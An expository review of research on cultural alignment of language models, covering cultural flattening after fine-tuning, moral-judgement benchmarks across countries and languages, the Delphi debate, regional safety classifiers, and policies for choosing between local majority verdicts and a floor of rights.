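### Cultural flattening after fine-tuning

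Fine-tuning can raise a model's average accuracy and still cause cultural flattening. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested for this in six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used answers from people in 14 countries to 31 World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as trust in foreigners and attendance at religious services. Each prompt gave one respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 20 respondents per country and tested them on 80 others.

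They calculated two scores:

alignment = E[S(M(q | p, c), H(q | p, c))]

diversity = E[1 − S(M(q | pᵢ, cᵢ), M(q | pⱼ, cⱼ))], where cᵢ ≠ cⱼ

Here M is the model's answer to question q as person p from country c, H is the real person's answer, and E is an average. S is the similarity of two answers, y₁ and y₂. For ordered options it is 1 − |y₁ − y₂| ÷ (k − 1), where k is the number of options, so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. For other questions it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Diversity is a graded form of output divergence between one model's answers when it is set to two different countries.

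Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral) on a scale of 100. Diversity fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After training on 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
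| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | – | – |

The human figure is a poor target because it mixes differences between cultures with differences between individuals. Suppose 70% of people in one country answer yes to a question and 40% do in another. Two people drawn from different countries disagree 54% of the time. Two people from the same country disagree 42% of the time in the first country and 48% in the second, averaging 45%. Only 9 of the 54 points come from the difference between the countries. For any yes-or-no question, that part is (p − q)², where p and q are the two countries' shares of yes answers.

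Zhang and colleagues report no figure for pairs from the same country, so we don't know how much of the 37.9 is cultural. It may be a small part, since in Davani and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, country explained far less of the variance than differences between individuals did. But answers to survey questions about religion probably vary more by country than ratings of rude comments do.

The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which can also distort its diversity score. A model that had learned the exact share of yes answers in each of the two countries would answer yes for everyone in the first and no for everyone in the second, giving a diversity of 100 where people have 54. If the second country's share were 55% instead of 40%, the same model would answer yes for everyone in both, giving a diversity of zero where people have 48. A score below the human figure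 therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost cultural knowledge.

Comparing each model before and after training avoids this problem and gives stronger evidence of flattening. The fine-tuned models gave an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different answers per question, down from 2.1 to 2.7. But some of the lost diversity was probably error. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would have a diversity of 50. Before fine-tuning, the more diverse models also tended to have lower alignment (a correlation of −0.91 across the six).

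In Zhang and colleagues' results, the share of model answers that matched the most common human choice rose from about 40% to between 46% and 58%. This only partly supports their conclusion that the models settled on the majority's answers, because a model that always gave the most common choice would score 100%.

When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time, although 54% of people had answered "Trust somewhat". The researchers suggest that the models chose an answer close to several popular ones. But if a model gives only one answer, the researchers' own similarity score is highest when that answer is the one more than half of people gave, so the models' responses were less accurate as well as less diverse.

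Average alignment can also rise while alignment with one group falls. For the Nigerian respondents whose answers the models predicted worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training on all 14 countries. Alignment with this group also fell for both Llama models but rose for the other three models. All six did worse than before when the training data left out the United States and Australia, a result that is hard to attribute to too much Western data.

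The study tested only ordinary supervised fine-tuning on small models, so other methods may flatten variation in answers less. A team that wants to check its own model should sample the model's answers in proportion to their probabilities, then measure how much both the model's answers and people's answers differ between and within countries.

### Models without culture-specific training

Most deployed models have not been trained specifically on a country's moral labels, so how well they match each country's labels is a useful point of comparison. GPT-4 matched American labels better, which suggested an Anglophone bias. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion about GPT-3.5, but the evidence there is less clear. GPT-3.5 matched British labels best (72.5%) and South African labels worst (69.3%), but it also matched Singaporean labels (71.9%) better than American ones (70.6%). For Orca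 2, Flan-T5 and OPT, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity, is a clearer counterexample. Davani and colleagues found that its scores correlated most strongly with majority votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and most weakly with those from Oceania and the region containing China and Japan. They suggest that the crowdworkers behind such tools often come from the Global South, and that the tool's high scores match raters who take offence more often. The second explanation is incomplete, because a correlation doesn't depend on how strict the tool or the raters are on average.

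Models' moral judgements now agree much more closely with survey answers. GPT-3's scores correlated with World Values Survey answers on moral topics at 0.35 to 0.41. In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for o1-mini. Averaged over all 20 models, it was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

That gap is large, but part of it may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a refusal or "don't know" as a neutral answer, which pulls a country's average towards the middle if many people decline to answer. They also prompted every model in English.

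### Naming the country

Naming a country in the prompt may change a model's answers without improving them. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in a named country, 6.5% to 8% of its verdicts changed. Accuracy did not improve for any country, and for Singapore it fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. The study had no control that made an irrelevant change to the prompt, which might have altered nearly as many verdicts.

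Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the change in answers separately from the change in fit. They asked four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. Let B be a model's answer in English with no country named, R its answer under a new prompt, and H the distribution of people's answers. With d now standing for a distance from 0 to 1,

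shift = d(R, B)

improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The table compares asking in the country's language, without naming the country, with asking how someone from the country would answer:

| Model | Shift, language only | Improvement | Shift, country forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
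| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Claude's answers shifted almost as much as Gemini's when the models were asked for a forecast, but they improved only a quarter as much. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the forecasting prompt moved Qwen's answers further from people's. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.031 when told to answer as if it came from the country, but by only 0.007 when told that the user came from there.

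The largest improvements were in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. The answers given without a country cue were further from people's own answers there and had more room to improve, so the larger gains don't mean the models now fit those countries best. All four models adjusted their answers most successfully on religious questions and did worse on trust in institutions. On that subject, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and did not reproduce the high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

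Disagreement within a country also adds to the remaining distances. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the best single answer is at a distance of 0.4 from the human distribution. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a distribution, so a country with divided opinions will look badly served however well the model has learned its views. Reporting the best achievable distance for each country would make the scores easier to compare.

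### Language and unprompted recognition

The language of a question can matter more than the origin of the labels. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in six languages. On UniMoral, which speakers of each language had labelled, they report that the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each possible answer, giving more weight to more common answers.

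The Hindi score is too low to be explained by a clash of values alone. If the labels split evenly between two answers, a program that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 0.67 for that answer and 0 for the other, so its weighted F1 is 0.33. The models may have failed at the task in Hindi for reasons unrelated to moral views. Results on a Chinese dataset, translated into the other five languages, also count against a purely cultural explanation. The highest score, 0.51, was for questions in Russian, and scores were higher in English than in Chinese, although Chinese annotators had supplied the labels.

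Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested whether models notice a cultural problem that nobody has pointed out. They wrote 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, in one language per country. In a typical Turkish scenario, someone asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The table gives the share of relevant answers in which the model noticed the problem:

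| Model | United States | South Korea | India | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 89% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 88% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Average of ten models | 69.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 38.5% |

Gemini and Claude did about as well in South Korea as in the United States, so models don't always serve non-Western countries worse. Building a model for a particular country didn't guarantee a better result either. Most of the 27 local models detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country's scenarios.

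These rates don't isolate culture, because each country had its own scenarios and its own language. For non-European languages, the models detected more problems when the prompts were in English. GPT-5.2 also judged the answers, and Choi and colleagues checked its judgements against people's in seven of the ten countries, not including Türkiye.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the low rates. The ten models recognised an average of 83% of the cultural problems when the researchers asked about them directly, but 50% when the same problems were part of a larger task. A team that tests its classifier only with short, direct questions could therefore overestimate how well the classifier will serve a group in ordinary use.

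### A table for reporting results

A study that compares groups should report the following figures for each group or pair of groups. The last column continues the invented example of groups A and B.

| What to report | How to measure it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and labels | People per group, and labels per test item | 750 people and 25 labels in each group |
| Difference in labels | Share of the same items on which the groups' majority verdicts differ | 12% |
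| Output divergence | Models trained on different groups, given identical inputs | 17% |
| Noise baseline | Models trained on separate, equal-sized samples from one group | 9% |
| Excess divergence | Output divergence minus the baseline, with a 95% interval | 8 points (4 to 12) |
| Accuracy for each group | Each group's model against that group's labels | 81% and 74% |
| Performance gap | Difference between those accuracies | 7 points |
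| Human score | Each annotator against the majority of the others | 90% and 80% |
| Simplest possible score | Always giving the group's most common label | 60% and 60% |
| Corrected score | (m − c) ÷ (h − c) | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Items left out | Share of items without a majority verdict | 2% and 5% |
| Variety among people | Disagreement between people from different groups, and from the same group | 54% and 45% |
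| Variety in outputs | The same two figures for the model's answers | 20% and 18% |
| Test conditions | Model version, language, exact prompt and how the study chose each answer | BERT, English, no group named, most likely answer |

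## Deciding whether a model should adopt a group's moral labels

Even a large, carefully measured difference between two countries' models doesn't show which model either country should use. One could argue that a model should give the verdicts of the country where it is used, because people in the two countries label the same acts differently and a model can learn either set of labels. Each step of that argument depends on a further premise.

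1. The labels differ, so the countries' moral standards differ. This follows only if the difference doesn't come from translation, recruitment, noise or unequal knowledge of the facts.
2. A model can learn a country's labels, so it can predict what people there would say. This follows only if the annotators resemble the people who will live with the model. In Qatar, for example, a team would first have to decide whether foreign residents' labels count, since country is only a proxy for culture.
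3. The model can predict the country's verdict, so it should give that verdict as its own. This needs a moral premise, such as "what most people in a country call wrong is wrong there" or "the people of a country are entitled to decide how machines there judge".

Researchers can check the first two premises by shuffling annotators, translating items and comparing samples. The third needs an argument instead.

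### The case for local verdicts

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* that a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible to construct, because cultures define morality differently. They propose that an AI should instead learn a community's values as a child does, by watching others and taking part. It could then keep up as those values change.

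A developer who ignores local values usually ends up with the values of whoever supplied the labels, and these are rarely neutral. Delphi's labels came mostly from American crowdworkers, and Fraser and colleagues note that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tend to be younger than Americans in general and more often Democrats. American liberals tend to value care and fairness more than conservatives do, and loyalty, authority and purity less. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) make a similar complaint about the filters that screen requests to chatbots. They want regional communities to set their own safety standards instead of accepting boundaries that come from dominant languages.

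Moral disagreement between cultures doesn't by itself show that a universal code is impossible. Doctors in two countries may disagree about whether a drug works, but that doesn't mean it works in one country and fails in the other. One objection to this comparison is that no trial could settle a moral dispute. But if no moral rule holds everywhere, then neither does the rule that machines should follow local morality. Even if a complete universal code is impossible, a short list of universal prohibitions may be achievable.

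The comparison with a child explains how people acquire values, but not whether those values are good. A child who grows up among people who despise a minority learns to despise it too. Children can come to question what their parents taught them, but an AI that copies a group's average behaviour has no obvious way to do this. The average can also hide wide differences within the group, as it did in the cooking game.

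A more modest defence of adopting a group's labels is that people who live with a system should have a say in how it treats them, much as they have a say in their laws. This argument doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. It is a good reason to consult local people, but labels are a poor way to do it. Annotators do a paid task, often without knowing what their answers will decide. They don't hear each other's reasons, and nobody can vote to overturn the result.

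### Delphi, its critics and its authors' reply

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) develops this objection in a critique of Delphi. It compares Delphi's method with a contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. That average can be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no similar check for moral judgements, so an average of them is only a typical opinion.

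Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. A model trained on labels from such a place could learn the prejudice, and it would score well for doing so because its judgements would match those labels. Recruiting a more representative sample wouldn't help, since the labels would then reflect the prejudice more accurately.

Talat and colleagues call a moral model derived from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or object. They argue that a society's ethics develop through dissent, citing the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people. If the local majority were always right, every reformer would be mistaken until more than half the country agreed. A model trained on the majority's labels would lag behind even the majority, because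 the labels were collected before it was trained.

They also ask who is responsible for the verdicts. Annotators can answer for their own judgements, but they don't control what a model does with them. The company behind the model can present its verdicts as what the people believe. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but it's hard to challenge a verdict that nobody in particular holds.

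Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that don't make moral judgements at all. They want developers to build safety into AI the way a seat belt prevents injuries without understanding ethics. That works better for a car than for a content filter, which has to treat some jokes as hateful and others as harmless. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives sorting job applications and deciding on loans as two more tasks where software can't avoid such choices. The critique is therefore more convincing against a general moral oracle like Delphi than against every use of moral labels.

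The premise that a majority decides what is right faces its hardest test when the majority accepts violence. One topic in the World Values Survey is a man beating his wife. Imagine that 50 men and 50 women in one country judge a more specific act, a man hitting his wife because she went out without telling him:

| | Wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 15 | 35 |
| Women | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone | 45 | 55 |

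The majority label is "not wrong". If a woman asked a model trained on these labels about her own marriage, it would give her the answer that most women in the sample rejected. Counting only the women's votes would change the label here, but a vote would still decide it, and the blow would hurt just as much if 30 of the 50 women had also said "not wrong". Anyone who rejects the majority's answer is relying on some other standard, and has to say what it is and when it applies.

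Annotators' prejudices can also affect a dataset in less obvious ways. Takeshita and Rzepka warn that their Japanese dataset may contain discriminatory biases, such as gender bias.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, accept part of this criticism. In a later version of their first paper, they discuss whether generating moral judgements reinforces norms. In their 2025 paper, they state that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether an improved successor should ever give moral advice.

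They defend learning from labels by arguing that it limits the influence of the researchers' own values. Researchers who write down general principles have to choose them, but they have less discretion when they use a large collection of other people's judgements. They also see some reason for optimism about moral agreement, citing work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems.

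They agree that labels alone aren't enough to address prejudice. They follow John Rawls's later view that principles of justice should correct the patterns found in people's judgements, and they tried two ways of doing this.

For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and had annotators correct the wrong answers. After training on the corrections, the share of human-rights statements that the model contradicted fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill":

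1. It breaks a description such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts and rewords it.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and the verdicts that the rules imply.
3. It marks which of these verdicts conflict.
4. It searches for the overall judgement that leaves the least conflict.

Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

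This is a serious answer to the charge of prejudice, though the rules bring back some of the discretion that Jiang and colleagues wanted to limit. It is a less convincing answer to the charge that Delphi issues verdicts, because Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games. In these uses, Delphi's predictions determine what another program does, so they work as verdicts even if its makers call them something else.

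GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi's developers wanted it to eventually give answers suited to a culture or group. In their 2025 paper, they also call for AI that is sensitive to differences between societies, but they hope to teach it moral universals too.

### Local knowledge and local values

Some of the information in local labels is useful whatever one thinks about moral authority. Chu and colleagues give the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere. A sentence about a man sharing a bed with his *xífù* would get very different labels in Taiwan and elsewhere, even if everyone agreed about marriage and incest.

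Gestures can work the same way. Two countries may agree that insulting a host is wrong and differ only on whether a kiss is an insult, so an outsider who learns what the kiss means can work out the local answer. The case of the man who hits his wife is different, because outsiders can know exactly what he did, why he did it and how his neighbours will react, and still call it wrong.

A team can estimate how much of a disagreement comes from missing knowledge. Suppose two groups disagree on 20 of 100 acts. The team gives new annotators from one group a short note on what each act means in the other group's country and what usually follows from it. The note doesn't say how people there judge the act. If the groups now disagree on only 8 acts, missing knowledge probably explains about 12 of the disagreements, and the other 8 more likely reflect values. A control group of new annotators should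 get equally long but irrelevant notes, because some of their verdicts will differ from the original annotators' anyway.

Offence is a difficult case. If people in a place find a greeting disrespectful, that is usually a good reason to choose another one. But if they find it disrespectful for a couple from different religions to marry, that hardly shows that the couple are doing wrong. Whether people will take offence is a fact that a model can learn from local knowledge, but deciding when their offence makes an act wrong is a question of values.

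### What two safety classifiers learned

Developers often justify training on local data by saying that it teaches a model local knowledge, but the same data can also contain values. Chu and colleagues built TWGuard, a filter for Taiwan, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts. The original prompts came from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular Taiwanese discussion board, and a language model wrote additional unsafe ones. On 665 other prompts from the same collection, F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965.

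Most of that gain seems to come from knowledge of the local language. Llama Guard had missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, and about 69% of those used a gossip-style question format from Taiwanese internet slang, which can disguise an insult or a harmful request as casual curiosity. It also missed sexual slang from Taiwanese Hokkien written in Chinese characters. An outsider could easily misread such prompts, whatever their values. The annotators also used categories of harm aligned with Llama Guard's own, so TWGuard mainly learned to recognise familiar kinds of harm in Taiwanese speech.

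Some of the gain wasn't specific to Taiwan. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in another language, TWGuard's F1 was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard. Chu and colleagues suggest that both collections contain informal wording and ambiguous requests. The score of 0.965 may be inflated because the training and test prompts came from the same sources.

The influence of values is easier to see in the comparison with Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba. In its strict setting, which treats "controversial" prompts as unsafe, it flagged 21 of the 532 prompts that the annotators had labelled safe, and 18 of those were about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and make a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine and its implications for Taiwan. A filter could interpret this request correctly and still block it, because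 the annotators' label, "safe", reflects a view about which political conversations a chatbot should take part in.

That view is easy to support because it allows more speech, but local values can also restrict speech. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage may have different expected labels in Singapore and Taiwan. If a Singaporean filter blocked these prompts, gay Singaporeans couldn't ask a chatbot about same-sex marriage. Calling the filter "adapted to the local context" would hide a moral decision. The TWGuard results are good evidence for using local knowledge, but they don't show that a community's majority should decide what everyone in it may ask.

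For IndicGuard, a filter covering English and ten Indian languages, the benefit of cultural data is hard to find. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained one version on generic safety data and another on the same data plus "culture-adaptive" examples involving subjects such as religion and caste. These are their F1 scores for all languages combined:

| Training data | Users' prompts | Chatbots' replies |
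|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.820 | 0.785 |
| Generic and culture-adaptive | 0.821 | 0.784 |

In Bramhecha and colleagues' per-language results, both scores fell in all eleven languages, by up to 2.6 points. That doesn't fit well with the almost unchanged combined scores, but neither set of figures shows a benefit. They conclude that each type of data brought a measurable improvement, but these results don't support that conclusion for the cultural examples.

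This may be because the cultural examples were machine-translated from Hindi into the other languages and kept their original labels. The Tamil examples therefore don't include Tamil speakers' own slang or judgements. An overall test may also hide an improvement on the prompts that require cultural knowledge.

One example is a request in Marathi for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, the period of British rule in India. Its label is "unsafe", in the category of identity hate. A reader can understand the request without knowing local slang. The label reflects a view about which historical arguments a chatbot may help with, and a Marathi-speaking student could reasonably disagree with that view.

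Asking annotators separately what a text means in their community and whether a filter should block it would make it easier to distinguish their interpretations from their judgements about blocking. A team could then use the interpretations everywhere and decide how much authority to give the judgements.

### Four policies for one question

Suppose a chatbot's developer has the labels from the imagined country where 55 of 100 people accept a man hitting his wife for going out. In the same country, 80 of 100 call it wrong to greet a host with a kiss. Four policies would produce these answers:

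| Policy | Hitting his wife | Kissing the host |
|---|---|---|
| Local majority verdict | Not wrong | Wrong |
| One shared standard, which forbids only serious harm | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Spread of views | 45 of 100 people call it wrong, including 30 of the 50 women | 80 of 100 people call it wrong |
| Local verdicts above a fixed floor of rights | Wrong | Wrong |

Oliveira and colleagues come closest to defending the local majority verdict, although they would have an AI learn it from behaviour instead of labels. Their 2023 paper sets no limit on which norms an AI should pick up. Adopting the majority verdict takes little effort and lets users know what their neighbours are likely to think. But it overrules the 45 people who object, which is cultural flattening within one country. Opinion is also so evenly split that the chatbot's verdict on the violence could depend on whom the team happened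 to recruit.

A shared standard protects the wife wherever she lives. Gert's ten rules are an example, since he presented them as part of a common morality. But somebody has to write the standard, and people elsewhere may reasonably suspect that it is one culture's morality under another name. A standard short enough for everyone to accept also covers little of ordinary life, and in this example it would allow a visitor to insult the host.

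A model can report the spread of views without going beyond what the labels support. Talat and colleagues accept surveys as a way of describing what people think, and Chu and colleagues point out that chatbots, unlike most filters, can explain several perspectives. To report the spread, the developer needs every annotator's label and a sample good enough to justify the percentages. The more serious problem is that "45 of 100 people call it wrong" doesn't much help the woman who asks about violence against her, and it may make that violence look like a matter of taste. A program that has to decide whether to approve a loan or block a message also needs a rule for turning the percentage into a decision.

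Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes the case for a floor. Social norms change, so a machine has to learn them from people, but there are basic moral norms that it should grasp without such evidence. Otherwise, Olson argues, its outputs will be ethical only if it is lucky enough to receive ethical inputs. In its simplest form, the policy is:

answer = the verdict that a listed right requires, if one applies; otherwise, the local majority verdict

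Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid are steps in this direction, but neither enforces a fixed minimum standard. Delphi+ still contradicted some of the human-rights statements, and Delphi-Hybrid weighs its rules against Delphi's predictions, which can override a rule.

The floor has to protect some acts as well as forbid others. Annotators who accept a husband hitting his wife may well say that she was wrong to go out without telling him. A floor that only forbade violence would not rule out that judgement, even though the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes freedom of movement.

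Choosing the list of rights is as contentious as choosing a shared standard, although a short list leaves more for local people to decide. The list is also hard to apply because rights can conflict, as free expression and protection from discrimination do in disputes about hate speech. It will also miss some harms, and local majorities will decide those cases.

A floor also lowers a model's measured accuracy. If the floor overrides the local majority on 3% of test items, and the model would have predicted the majority correctly on 85% of those, accuracy against local labels falls by about 2.6 points. The floor is meant to produce these disagreements, so a team can't use accuracy to choose between the policies. It should report the overridden items separately, so that readers don't mistake deliberate overrides for errors.

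For a chatbot, the most defensible choice seems to be applying a floor of rights and reporting the spread of views. It would tell the woman that her husband was wrong to hit her, even if many people around her would disagree, and it would tell the visitor that most people there find a kiss rude. A filter can only block or allow, so it needs a floor of rights and a written local policy. Whoever runs either system should publish the list of rights and name someone to answer complaints about it. That would partly meet Talat and colleagues' objection that nobody is responsible for the verdicts.
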